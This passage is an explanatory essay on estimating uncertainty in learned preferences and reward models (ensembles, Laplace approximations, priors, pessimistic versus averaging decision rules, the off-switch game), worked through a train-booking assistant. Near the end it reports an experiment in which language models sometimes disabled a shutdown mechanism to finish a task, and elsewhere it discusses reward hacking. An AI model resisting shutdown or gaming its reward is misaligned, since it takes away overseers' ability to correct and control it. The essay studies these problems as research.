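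An ensemble's implicit prior is in effect the set of functions that training can reach from the random starting weights, and it can be badly overconfident about a feature that never varied in the training data. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) proved in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that a weight in a neural network can behave like c, the value of sleeping aboard. If the weight's input is zero throughout the training data, and the weight is independent of the others in the prior, the data leave its prior unchanged. They also showed that ordinary training, which looks for the single most probable set of weights, sets such a weight to its most probable value under the prior.

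The peak is usually zero. If the developer trains five copies of the booking formula with a penalty on large weights, all five will set c to £0. The spread of their estimates is then £0, so the ensemble shows no uncertainty about c, even though £0 is only a guess that all five share.

Without the penalty, c never moves from its random starting value, because training adjusts each weight in proportion to its input. The spread then depends on how widely the programmer scattered the starting values. If their standard deviation was £5, the night train could be better only if c were more than five standard deviations above zero, so the ensemble would be practically certain that the day train was better.

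Drawing weights from the full posterior avoids this false agreement, but can make predictions worse. Izmailov and colleagues tried it with an image classifier. On clean pictures, the classifier beat an ordinarily trained network by more than 5 percentage points, but on heavily pixelated ones it got 44% right, compared with the network's 69%. Inputs that had been constant in training now varied, and the classifier multiplied them by random weights. Izmailov and colleagues got better results with a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training data don't vary. This makes sense when the new variation is irrelevant, like specks on a photograph. For a bed, it would mean assuming that c is close to zero.

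### Ensembles that share their errors

Members of an ensemble can also share assumptions through their training. Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model already trained on a large body of text (pretraining) and training it further on human choices.

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) describes an early test of ensembles whose members all started from the same pretrained model. To know the noise exactly, Gleave and Irving replaced the human judges with a model whose probabilities they could read. The ensemble's probabilities for real human choices were well calibrated, so answers it gave a 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time. But the spread between members was a poor guide to where the ensemble was wrong. Its rank correlation with the error was at most 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect ordering.

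Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, varied the pretraining as well. For each task and model size, they pretrained five language models and turned each into five reward models. On familiar data, the accuracy of the 25 reward models had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the task and model size. But on two tasks, a pair of reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate each other's top-ranked answers.

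Ensembles with different pretraining were therefore more reliable, but they still failed when every member made the same mistake. For example, assistants trained with these ensembles overused formulaic answers. The members had all learned from the same human choices, and training them with new random numbers can't correct a misleading pattern in those choices.

More recent work on other kinds of model reaches similar conclusions. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) finds that ensembles mostly capture the randomness of training, which contributes more to uncertainty than variation in the data sample does. Neither would help the booking assistant much with beds, because resampling 40 daytime journeys can't produce a night train. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that separately trained networks agreed closely even on unfamiliar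 inputs, where their errors grew. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which covers models of engineering simulations, notes that ensembles never explicitly compare a new input with the training data, so developers have to test whether disagreement rises on unfamiliar inputs.

One remedy is to build disagreement in. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, gave each member of an ensemble a random network that training never changes:

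member's score = trained part + λ × fixed random part

The trained parts learn to cancel the differences between the random parts where there are data, but the differences can remain elsewhere. For the booking assistant, each member could have a fixed random value for a bed. The analyst would then have to choose how widely these values vary, and so would explicitly choose a prior for c.

Qiao and colleagues applied this to models that predict whether a partly worked solution will reach the right answer. Across four sets of problems, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates was 0.186 with their method, 0.257 with a standard model, and 0.286 with a rival method that also models uncertainty. The random parts account for only some of the improvement, because the system also learned how much weight to give each member and was designed to favour lower scores. The result also concerns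 correct answers, which are easier to check than preferences.

### One trained model and its last layer

A Laplace approximation needs only one trained model. The developer puts a bell-curve prior on the weights, trains the model to find the most probable weights, and measures how sharply the posterior falls as the weights move away from those values. The sharper the fall, the more precisely the data determine the weights. The approximate posterior is a bell curve centred on the most probable weights, with the same curvature there as the true posterior.

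This gives the right answer for c. The data don't affect the curvature in that direction, so the curvature comes entirely from the prior and the approximate posterior is as wide as the prior. The method does worse when very different sets of weights explain the choices equally well, because the curvature around one set doesn't reflect the others. If the trained model's weights describe a traveller who values time, the approximation may miss the possibility that the traveller was merely in a hurry.

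The curvature of a whole language model is usually too expensive to calculate, so many developers treat only the last layer as uncertain. The rest of the network turns each option into a list of numbers z, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of them. In *RewardUQ*, the weights have a bell-curve prior with variance 1/λ. The uncertainty about an option is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = λI + sum of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

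where z⁺ describes the chosen option, z⁻ the rejected one, I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over the recorded choices. This version leaves out a factor that gives more influence to close choices, which makes H easier to update.

Suppose z has two numbers, for speed and for sleeping aboard. In each of 40 choices the options differ by 1 in speed and by 0 in sleeping aboard, and λ is 1. H then has 41 in the entry for speed and 1 in the entry for sleeping aboard. We can use the same formula for the difference between two options:

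| How the two options differ | Uncertainty about the difference in utility |
|---|---|
| By 1 in speed | √(1/41) = 0.16 |
| By 1 in speed and 1 in sleeping aboard | √(1/41 + 1) = 1.01 |
| By 1 in speed and 0.1 in sleeping aboard | √(1/41 + 0.01) = 0.19 |

The middle row is the result we want for a night train. We get the bottom row if the bed barely changes the output of the layers before the last one. Training only on day trains gives those layers no practice in responding to beds. The method treats the earlier layers as certain, so it then handles the night train as a slightly unusual day train.

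The width of the prior is also hard to justify. In a direction that the data never touch, u is 1/√λ for a difference of 1. *RewardUQ* tried values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 for λ, which give uncertainties of about 32, 10 and 3. Each value was best for at least one starting model. *RewardUQ* chose between them using a sample of the same kind as the training data, where the uncertainty in untouched directions hardly matters.

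### A small subspace of the weights

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, let weights in every layer vary, but only in a few combinations. Their method has five steps:

1. Train the whole network on a small set of choices and save its weights at intervals along the way.
2. Find the directions in which the weights moved most during training.
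3. Describe any allowed network as the trained one plus some movement along these directions. The main experiments used 200 directions, with a bell-curve prior centred on no movement.
4. After each new answer, update the bell curve with an extended Kalman filter, which approximates the effect of a small movement with a straight line.
5. Draw movements from the bell curve, convert them into full networks and measure how much their predictions differ.

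The prior treats the weights as certain in every other direction, which is convenient when the 200 directions contain everything that matters. But if no early choice involved a bed, step 1 never changed the weights for sleeping aboard. None of the directions changes them either, so every network drawn in step 5 gives them the same value. Zhou and Biyik also tried random directions, which did as well or better once there were enough of them. Random directions would let the weights for sleeping aboard vary, but how much would depend on how the programmer scaled the directions.

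Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, with simulated judges answering 60 questions about each. Averaged over the tasks, it predicted new answers at least as well as ensembles, dropout (which switches off random parts of a network to get varied predictions), a Laplace approximation and a sampling method for the last layer. It also ran about five times as fast as the ensemble. The new method could draw 100 networks while the ensemble had only five, but it was still the most successful when they limited every method to five.

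The evidence on calibration is thinner, coming from three runs on one task. The subspace method had the lowest calibration error and the second-best score on another measure, but the test questions came from the same kind of data as the training questions. These results support using the method to learn quickly within a familiar task, but they don't establish that its uncertainty grows outside one. None of the methods did well on answers from a crowd of real people, whose preferences differed.

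### How well do the methods compare?

*RewardUQ* compares the methods on a larger scale. It tests an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a fixed language model, an ensemble of eight lightly modified language models, dropout, and the Bayesian last layer. The training data came from three collections of human or AI preferences, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. The language models had between 0.6 billion and 32 billion weights, although the two methods that needed the most computation were tested only up to 4 billion. The test set was RewardBench, a separate collection covering chat, safety and reasoning.

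A prediction counts as confident if the ranges for the two answers' scores don't overlap. The comparison rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalises it in wrong ones:

score = confident and right ÷ (right + 0.2 × wrong) − confident and wrong ÷ (wrong + 0.2 × right)

If a model gets 75 of 100 comparisons right, 45 of them confidently, and is confidently wrong in 5, it scores 45 ÷ 80 − 5 ÷ 40, or 0.44. If it were confident in all 100 comparisons, it would score 75 ÷ 80 − 25 ÷ 40, or 0.31.

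The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings, but fell behind the ensemble of small networks on the collection of 62,000 comparisons. The starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that kept the language model fixed did much better when that model had already learned from 26 million other comparisons. This fits the example of the bed, since uncertainty in a last layer can cover only features that the rest of the network represents. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to their greater overconfidence.

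Calibration was reasonable on average, with errors typically below 0.10. But a model can have a low average error and still fail on rare, unfamiliar cases. If its calibration error is 0.02 on 95% of comparisons and 0.50 on the other 5%, its overall error is at most 0.044. RewardBench differs from the training collections, so it tests some extrapolation, but the published results don't separate familiar comparisons from unfamiliar ones. We therefore can't tell whether uncertainty was highest on the least familiar comparisons.

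Duan and colleagues reported separate results for unfamiliar data. Their reward model has priors that keep most of its factors near zero. They trained it on 40,000 comparisons, using a language model with 2 billion weights, and measured how often it picked the better answer.

| Test data | Standard reward model | Ensemble | Duan and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 68.8% | 69.9% | 74.2% |
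| HHH-Alignment | 70.3% | 72.2% | 83.6% |
| MT-Bench | 69.1% | 71.1% | 75.2% |
| RewardBench | 64.5% | 65.2% | 72.5% |

The model with the new priors also beat a standard model trained on ten times as many comparisons, on all four tests. So a prior can help a lot with unfamiliar data of a broadly similar kind. But these results measure accuracy, and a more accurate model can still be overconfident when it is wrong. The model represents both noise and epistemic uncertainty, but Duan and colleagues' main experiments don't test whether its uncertainty rises on the unfamiliar sets.

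### Simulating choices before using the record

Someone building an elicitation system can run some checks with existing methods. The easiest is a prior predictive check, which is done before using any data. The analyst draws many imaginary travellers from the prior, simulates each one's choices, and judges whether real people could plausibly choose that way.

For the booking assistant, each imaginary traveller values an hour at an amount drawn evenly from £0 to £60 and has a c drawn from one of three bell curves. Each traveller chooses between the £70 night train and the £90 day train.

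| Prior for c | Travellers who take the night train | Travellers who would pay over £100 to get or avoid a bed |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on £0, standard deviation £20 | 9% | Almost none |
| Centred on £90, standard deviation £20 | 46% | 31% |
| Centred on £0, standard deviation £200 | 32% | 62% |

The last prior implies that most people would pay more than the day train's fare just to get or avoid a bed. That is hard to believe, even though the prior might look like a modest admission of ignorance. A railway that knew roughly how many passengers use its other night trains could also question the 9% or the 46%.

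The same check works for a neural network, even though a human reader can't interpret its weights. The analyst draws random networks from the prior and compares their choices. If nearly all of them make the same choice about night trains, the prior contains little disagreement to carry over into the posterior.

The analyst can also compare the spread of c before and after using the record. If the spread has shrunk even though no recorded option had a bed, either the prior links c to something else or the approximation has lost some uncertainty, and the analyst should find out which.

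### Withholding a region of the record

The usual way to test a model is to withhold some cases at random and predict them. This test is too easy for uncovered situations, because a case withheld at random usually has close neighbours in the rest of the record. If the traveller's 40 choices were spread evenly over journeys of three to seven hours, the journey lengths would be only about six minutes apart.

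Qiao and colleagues trained a model on a large collection of mathematical problems but withheld a whole region, every problem from one geometry set. The model's errors were centred on zero for new problems from a set that was in the training data, but were substantially larger for the withheld geometry set.

A test on the train record could go like this:

1. Set aside every choice in which either train takes more than six hours. Suppose there are 12, which leaves 28.
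2. Fit the model to the 28, and use only those 28 to set any length-scale or penalty.
3. Predict the 12, and write down the probability and the epistemic uncertainty for each.
4. Put the 12 back and repeat the exercise with 12 choices picked at random, several times over.
5. Compare the results for the long journeys with those for the random sets.

A sound model should be less certain about the long journeys than about the random sets, and its probabilities should match its success rate on both. Suppose its predictions for 12 choices on long journeys have an average probability near 90%, but only 7 are correct. If each prediction really had a 90% chance of being right, 7 or fewer would be correct in less than one in 200 such tests. The analyst should then shorten the length-scale for long journeys or widen the prior there. With 10 correct, there would be little cause for concern, since a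 model with a true 90% success rate gets 10 or fewer right about a third of the time. A test of 12 choices can reveal serious overconfidence, but it is too small to detect a slight error reliably.

This traveller followed much the same rule throughout the record, so the simple formula with one value for an hour would probably pass. That gives some support for using the same value for an eighth hour of daytime travel, but less for using it for the tenth hour of an overnight journey.

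The test provides no support in the case of the bed, because sleeping aboard is zero in both the 28 choices and the 12. Assistants A and B would therefore get identical scores on this test, and on any other that withholds part of the same record, even though they disagree by £90 about c.

The analyst can run a closer test by simulating a feature that never varied in the record. Some of the traveller's trains involved a change, so the analyst could remove all of them, fit the model to the direct trains, and see what it predicts for a journey with a change. If the estimate from the full record is −£6 for a change, a prediction of £0 with a standard deviation of £20 is suitably uncertain, but a standard deviation of £1 would be too small. This tests how a method treats new features in general. But a change of trains is a familiar nuisance, so getting its uncertainty right is little evidence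 of how far wrong the model could be about a night in a bunk.

### Repeating the analysis under several priors

An analyst can use prior sensitivity analysis to find disagreement that withheld cases can't reveal. This means repeating the whole calculation with several defensible priors and checking which predictions change.

The priors have to differ on something the record leaves open. Suppose the analyst tries three uniform priors for the value of an hour: £0 to £60, £0 to £100, and £5 to £40. The record narrows all three to the range from £12 to £30, so the results are identical. This doesn't show that the assistant's advice about night trains is robust, because the analyst never varied the prior on c.

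Varying c is more informative. If c is independent of the value of an hour, the night train's average advantage is the prior average of c minus £64. The analyst can therefore report that the night train is, on average, the better booking for anyone whose prior for c averages more than £64. This threshold is more useful than a single probability because a traveller may be able to say which side of it they are on. The advice to pay £10 to save an hour on a day train is the same under all these priors, so the assistant can give it with confidence.

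The analyst should also vary the links between c and the value of an hour, since different links moved c in opposite directions when the assistant used the same 40 choices. The equivalent for a large reward model is to change its starting language model, the width of its prior and the set of features it can represent. If the resulting models disagree about an answer, that is good evidence that the answer depends on assumptions. Agreement is weaker evidence that it does not, because models with different starting points may still have learned from the same people's choices.

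## How should the system choose when an option lies outside the record?

Suppose the booking assistant estimates the night train's utility as a bell curve with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A familiar day train has a utility of exactly 0.5. The assistant can also ask the traveller about the night train, which lowers utility by 0.02 because of the delay and annoyance. The assistant needs a rule for turning these numbers into a booking, and different sensible rules lead to different choices.

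An assistant that maximises expected utility compares the averages and books the night train. A pessimistic assistant might subtract one standard deviation first. That leaves the night train with 0.25, so this assistant books the day train.

Two other rules ignore probabilities and use only the lowest and highest believable values, say 0.1 and 0.95 for the night train. Under a worst-case rule, the assistant compares 0.1 with the day train's 0.5 and books the day train. Under minimax regret, it chooses the booking that could lose the least compared with the alternative. Booking the day train could lose 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, and booking the night train could lose 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.40, so it books the night train.

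Now let the assistant ask first, and suppose the answer reveals the night train's utility exactly.

| Rule | Night train | Day train | Ask, then book the better train | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.63 | Ask |
| Highest average minus one standard deviation | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.43 | Day train |
| Highest worst case | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.48 | Day train |
| Lowest maximum regret | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.02 | Ask |

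In the second row, the rule rejects asking and then booking the better train, even though this can never leave the traveller more than 0.02 below the day train. It would reject even a free question, because the standard deviation rises with good surprises as well as bad ones. A designer who wants a cautious assistant should therefore apply the penalty to the final booking and work out the value of asking separately.

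Minimax regret has a different weakness. Its result depends on where someone sets the limits of the believable values, and the calculation doesn't use the mean of 0.55. If the highest believable value were 0.85 instead of 0.95, the day train's maximum regret would fall to 0.35, and the assistant would book it if it couldn't ask.

### When the width of the uncertainty matters

If the assistant has one booking to make and no chance to learn anything first, expected utility depends only on the mean. The night train is better by 0.05 whether its standard deviation is 0.03 or 3. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the general result as well known: a system that can't learn more about its reward function behaves the same if we replace its uncertainty with an average. Measuring uncertainty carefully changes a single decision only if the system can ask,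 experiment or defer to someone, or if its designer made it cautious.

Asking is valuable when the answer could change the booking. The assistant would book the night train without asking. There is a 43.4% chance that this is a mistake, and in those cases the night train is worse by 0.222 on average. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.434 × 0.222, or about 0.096. In general, if the two options' means differ by m and the standard deviation of the difference is s,

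value of perfect information = s × φ(m ÷ s) − m × (1 − Φ(m ÷ s))

where m is positive, φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the share of the curve below a given point. The program that asked women about prenatal tests chose its questions by a value of this kind.

Here the value of a full answer depends heavily on the standard deviation. With the mean fixed at 0.55, a full answer is worth 0.0006 when the standard deviation is 0.03. It is worth 0.0198 when the standard deviation is 0.1, which is just too little to justify asking, and 0.215 when it is 0.6.

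Real answers are less informative, especially from someone who has never slept on a train. If the traveller's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the question is worth about 0.062 and the assistant should still ask. If the standard deviation is 1, the question is worth only 0.015, which is too little to justify asking.

### Asking until the possible regret is small

An assistant can also choose its questions without assigning probabilities to the possible utility functions. *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems* (Benabbou and Perny, 2017) describes a method that keeps every utility function that fits a person's answers and asks questions until the minimax regret over those functions falls below a chosen tolerance. As in the prenatal interviews, each question compares a certain outcome with a gamble between the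 best and worst outcomes. The method picks the outcome whose utility has the widest possible range and sets the chance of winning the gamble at the middle of that range, so either answer halves the range.

For the night train, the middle of the range from 0.1 to 0.95 is 0.525, so the assistant asks whether the traveller would rather take the night train or a gamble with a 52.5% chance of the best journey and a 47.5% chance of the worst. If the traveller prefers the night train, its utility is at least 0.525 and the assistant can book it with no regret. If the traveller prefers the gamble, the night train's utility is at most 0.525, so booking the day train could lose at most 0.025. Either answer cuts the maximum regret from 0.40 to at most 0.025.

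Benabbou and Perny ask only about outcomes that could affect the decision, because a full description of someone's preferences would take far more questions. They also avoid asking people to compare whole plans with many possible results, which people find difficult. But their guarantee assumes that people answer consistently. If a traveller misjudges the first gamble, the assistant searches the wrong half of the range and never rechecks that answer.

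### The case for pessimism

A system that searches through many options tends to pick one that it overrates. Averaging over a correct prior removes this bias, but nobody can check the prior for a situation the record doesn't cover before acting, and pessimism guards against a prior that is too optimistic.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that several pessimistic rules for reward models are versions of one formula. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way to train a language model with a reward model.) They imagine an opponent who can replace the system's beliefs with worse ones but pays more the further the new beliefs are from the old. The resulting score is

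cautious score = −b × ln(average of exp(−utility ÷ b))

where b sets how much the opponent pays. When b is very large, the opponent can change nothing and the score is the plain average. When b is close to zero, the score is the lowest value the system considers possible. For a bell curve, the formula reduces to

cautious score = mean − variance ÷ (2b)

The night train scores 0.55 − 0.045 ÷ b, so the assistant books the day train if b is below 0.9. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting b to the number that developers already use to limit how far training can move a language model from its starting point. They also derive a formula that adds the same amount for uncertainty instead of subtracting it. Since the mathematics allows either caution or optimism, the choice depends on the designer's purpose.

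The bell-curve version can be far too pessimistic when the reward models' scores split. Suppose eight of ten models score an answer at 0.8 and two score it at 0.1. With b at 0.05, the exact formula gives 0.18, while the bell-curve version gives −0.21, which is lower than any of the ten scores. The variance estimate is also unreliable in small ensembles, with a typical error of about 71% for five models.

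A penalty can only respond to uncertainty that the system measures. If every member of an ensemble values sleeping aboard at £0, their spread is zero and so is the penalty. Using an ensemble's lowest score can do worse than using the average when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike. Hahami and colleagues attribute this to the rule ignoring every score except the lowest. *RewardUQ* deliberately doesn't cover training language models with its uncertainty estimates, so it doesn't show which estimates would make a good penalty.

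There is evidence that penalties reduce reward hacking. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which cautious ways of combining reward models substantially reduced it, particularly when the training labels were noisy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) explains that plain scores are risky because a language model changes during training and writes answers unlike those the reward model learned from, yet the training treats every score as equally reliable. The paper proposes attaching an interval to each score and calibrating the intervals on withheld data, which works as long as those data resemble what the language model later writes.

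Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides each option's score by a number that grows with uncertainty:

adjusted score = average ÷ (1 + λ × uncertainty)

Singha's method measures uncertainty by combining disagreement within an ensemble of models with disagreement among simulated human judges. In a ten-by-ten grid with three traps that falsely offered reward, a standard agent visited traps about 4,290 times in the last 100 rounds of training, while Singha's agent visited them 274 times. The standard agent's average reward was 166, and Singha's agent's was 1.2. Much of that difference was false reward from the traps, but reaching the goal was worth 10, so the low average suggests that Singha's agent seldom reached it. The method assumes that rewards are most wrong where uncertainty is highest, which fails when every model and judge makes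 the same mistake.

Dividing also causes a problem for preferences learned from choices, because their utilities have no natural zero and the formula favors uncertain options when utilities are negative. With λ at 1, the night train scores 0.55 ÷ 1.3 = 0.42 and loses to the day train's 0.5. Subtracting 1 from both utilities changes no preference, but the night train then scores −0.45 ÷ 1.3 = −0.35 and beats the day train's −0.5.

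### The case for averaging

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) compares pessimism and averaging in a simple example. A player faces two slot-machine arms for 100 rounds. The record covers only the first arm, which pays out half the time. Across an ensemble of models trained on this record, predictions varied about ten times as much for the unseen arm as for the first.

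With a large enough penalty on uncertainty, the player always pulls the familiar arm. A player who averages over the ensemble tries the unseen arm, then settles on the better of the two. If the unseen arm is bad, the early trials leave the averaging player slightly worse off than the other player. If it is good, the averaging player does much better, because the other player never learns that it is good.

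A rough calculation shows why the possible gain is so much larger than the possible loss. Suppose the known arm pays out 50% of the time, for an expected 50 payouts in 100 trials. The unseen arm pays out either 20% or 80% of the time, and ten trials are enough to tell which. Trying a bad arm loses 10 × 0.3 = 3 expected payouts, while finding a good one gains 100 × 0.3 = 30. The experiment is worthwhile on average if the arm has more than a 3 ÷ 33, or 1 in 11, chance of being good.

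The player saw the result of every pull, but a booking assistant learns from trying the night train only if it finds out how the traveller felt about it. Without that feedback, it has risked giving the traveller a bad trip and gained no information.

Ni and colleagues then built a full system on this principle and tested it on 33 sets of recorded data from simulated robot tasks. It was competitive with pessimistic methods overall and set new best average scores on seven datasets. How well it did depended on the record:

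| Kind of record | Datasets | Where averaging was among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

The last row matters most for a record like the traveller's 40 day trains, which covers a narrow range of fairly good choices. Ni and colleagues suggest that their system may do poorly on such records because its ensemble represents the uncertainty badly. If so, the problem is the approximate posterior rather than averaging itself, but a real system has to use one.

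They also added penalties to their own system. On twelve walking and running tasks, a small penalty left the average score at about 80, while the largest reduced it to 57. But on one dataset with narrow coverage, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. The best penalty size varied by dataset, and they chose their main settings by checking performance in the true environment, which nobody can do for a situation that hasn't happened yet.

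### When a trial is irreversible

The averaging player had good reason to try the unseen arm because a bad result would use up only ten rounds. Suppose instead that the first pull commits the player to that arm for all 100. The player now loses 30 payouts if the arm is bad and gains 30 if it is good, so the chance that it is good has to be above 1 in 2, instead of 1 in 11, for the arm to be worth trying. The player's beliefs about the arm are the same, but the player can no longer use the result to make a better choice later.

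Expected utility gives this result without added pessimism, as long as the system's model includes the commitment. Expected utility also gives the assistant a strong reason to ask first. If the traveller is about to buy a non-refundable pass for 100 night trips, a full answer is worth 100 × 0.096 = 9.6 instead of 0.096, while asking still reduces utility by only 0.02. A designer can also look for a smaller commitment, such as one night on the train before buying the pass.

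The harder problem is a disaster that the prior leaves out. Under the night train's bell curve, a utility below −1 has a probability of less than one in a million. Suppose there is actually a 1% chance of something far worse, such as a medical emergency hours from a hospital, with a utility of −10. The night train's true average is then 0.99 × 0.55 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.44, and the day train is better. An assistant that relies on this bell curve will book the night train and will have no reason to ask about the traveller's health.

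The assistant can correct its beliefs after a traveller has a poor night's sleep, but after an irreversible disaster the correction comes too late to help that traveller. The case for extra caution is therefore strongest when a trial is irreversible and the prior may be missing something. Inverse reward design combined with a cautious planner kept a robot away from lava for a similar reason. Ni and colleagues recommend their method where the system can adapt as it goes, and suggest restoring penalties where safety is critical.

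### Uncertainty as a reason to explore

When trials are cheap and feedback is available, a system can add a bonus for uncertainty instead of a penalty. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, tested this on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer or pressing a handle. The robot learned what to do from comparisons between pairs of its own movements. It chose movements by

score = predicted reward + predicted later value + bonuses for uncertainty

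with separate bonuses for uncertainty about the reward, about how the world responds, and about the later value. It also asked about movements that looked both promising and uncertain. Once it had used up its questions, it dropped the bonuses and followed what it had learned.

The robot's success rate, averaged over training, was 76.1%, compared with 62.6% without the bonuses or the new way of choosing questions. Two earlier methods scored about 61%. Removing only the bonus for uncertainty about the reward, the part closest to preferences, lowered the average only slightly, to 75.5%. Removing the new way of choosing questions lowered it to 69.3%. Most of the benefit therefore came from exploring how the world works and from asking better questions. The comparisons the robot learned from were based on the task's true reward, so they all followed a single fixed standard.

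Bad estimates of uncertainty can lead a system to waste questions. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a study in which Gleave and Irving used an ensemble's disagreement to choose which comparisons to ask about. The reward model learned no better than it did from random comparisons, which they attributed partly to the similarity of the ensemble's members.

The rule for choosing what to propose can also reflect the interests of someone other than the traveller. Suppose the assistant can suggest either the night train or a day train that is probably a slight improvement, with an estimated value that has a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The day train has a 98% chance of being an improvement, but its expected improvement is only 0.02. The night train has a 57% chance, but its expected improvement is 0.146 if the traveller can turn it down. Benavoli and colleagues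 call maximising the chance of acceptance a "corporate" strategy. It leads to many small suggestions and many messages, which suits a company that charges by use.

### Leaving the decision to the traveller

The assistant can also propose the night train and let the traveller decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this choice as a game between a robot and a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait, which lets the human switch it off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain exactly what that is.

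If the human always chooses correctly and waiting loses nothing, deferring is never worse than acting alone. The human stops the plan only when it is bad, so the robot gains from being stopped. In the booking example, deferring to a traveller who always chooses correctly gains 0.096, the same as the value of perfect information. Deferring helps only if the human's choice depends on whether the plan is good. The robot has no reason to wait for someone who presses the switch at random, because their choice provides no information.

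People make mistakes, and then the result depends on how sure the system is. Benavoli and colleagues worked this out for a person whose judgements have bell-curve errors. Let m be the night train's expected advantage, s the assistant's standard deviation for that advantage, and t the standard deviation of the traveller's error in comparing the trains. If the assistant defers, the average gain over simply taking the day train is

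m × Φ(m ÷ T) + (s² ÷ T) × φ(m ÷ T), with T = √(s² + t²)

The assistant should defer if this is more than m, which is what it expects from booking the night train itself. With m at 0.05, the difference is:

| Assistant's standard deviation | Traveller never errs | Traveller's error is 0.1 | Traveller's error is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.096 | +0.090 | −0.001 |
| 0.1 | +0.020 | +0.008 | −0.022 |
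| 0 | 0 | −0.015 | −0.024 |

An assistant that is unsure what a traveller wants defers to them if they make only small errors. An assistant that is sure gains nothing by deferring to a traveller who makes no errors, and expects to lose by deferring to anyone else. Benavoli and colleagues proved that, in general, a system that maximises an imperfectly rational person's utility will stay under that person's supervision only if it represents uncertainty about that utility. If messages reduce the person's utility, a system that is sure of what they want won't defer even if they are perfectly rational.

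Uncertainty is necessary for a system to defer to a person, but it isn't sufficient, as the top right of the table shows. Sometimes the system is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a system can also underestimate a competent adult, for instance after the adult was forced to choose between options they couldn't compare, and that moves the system to the right in the table.

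Benavoli and colleagues checked the result in 1,000 simulations. In each one, a system learned a person's utility function from 30 noisy choices. A system that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. Three systems that kept a posterior deferred when that was the better option, and they made similar decisions even though two of them used rough approximations.

### Confident priors and unasked questions

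According to the proof, a system stops deferring when its posterior has no width, even if the posterior is centred far from the truth. Such a system also sees no value in asking a question, because it is sure of the answer and expects to learn nothing.

Assistant A believed that sleeping aboard was worth about £0, and Assistant B believed it was worth about £90, each with a standard deviation of £20. Given the record of 40 day trains, a perfect answer about the night train would be worth about 8p to A and £2.90 to B. If an interruption costs 50p, B asks and A doesn't. Even if B is right, A will keep booking day trains without asking, so it will never see a choice that could correct it. If A also treats each of those day trips as a refusal of the night train, it will become more confident in its wrong estimate.

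One safeguard is to give the assistant both priors. If it considers A's and B's equally likely to be right, a perfect answer is worth about £14.50, far more than under either alone, because the two priors lead to different bookings. If a sensitivity analysis shows that the choice of train depends on which defensible prior is used, the analyst can give the assistant all of those priors instead of picking one.

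Benavoli and colleagues also propose that developers use models that give probabilities instead of single predictions, let people say that they can't compare two options, and avoid penalising the system for sending messages. The last is hard to apply fully, because questions take people's time and the answers can become less useful as the questions continue. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) warns of the opposite failure, in which a system is so uncertain that it always asks, making it too inefficient to be useful.

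These protections still depend on the prior. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, assume that the person and the system both know the prior, though they accept that this is unlikely in practice. They leave open how much the results depend on the choice of prior and whether a designer could choose one that favours deferring.

Their later work proposes a safeguard for shutdown instructions that doesn't rely on the system's uncertainty. If obeying an instruction is worth a fixed number of points, the system will disobey whenever it expects to gain more by doing so, and a confident but wrong prior can lead it to expect that. They recommend lexical priority instead, which means the system first compares options by whether they obey the instruction and considers everything else only to break ties, so no expected gain can outweigh obedience.

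In one experiment, language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, the part of the input that is meant to take precedence. A developer therefore can't give an instruction lexical priority, meaning that it always overrides other goals, just by putting it in the system prompt.

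Under lexical priority, a traveller's instruction not to book the night train would always outweigh the booking assistant's own estimate. But lexical priority wouldn't make Assistant A mention the night train, and a traveller who has never heard of the train can't give an instruction about it.
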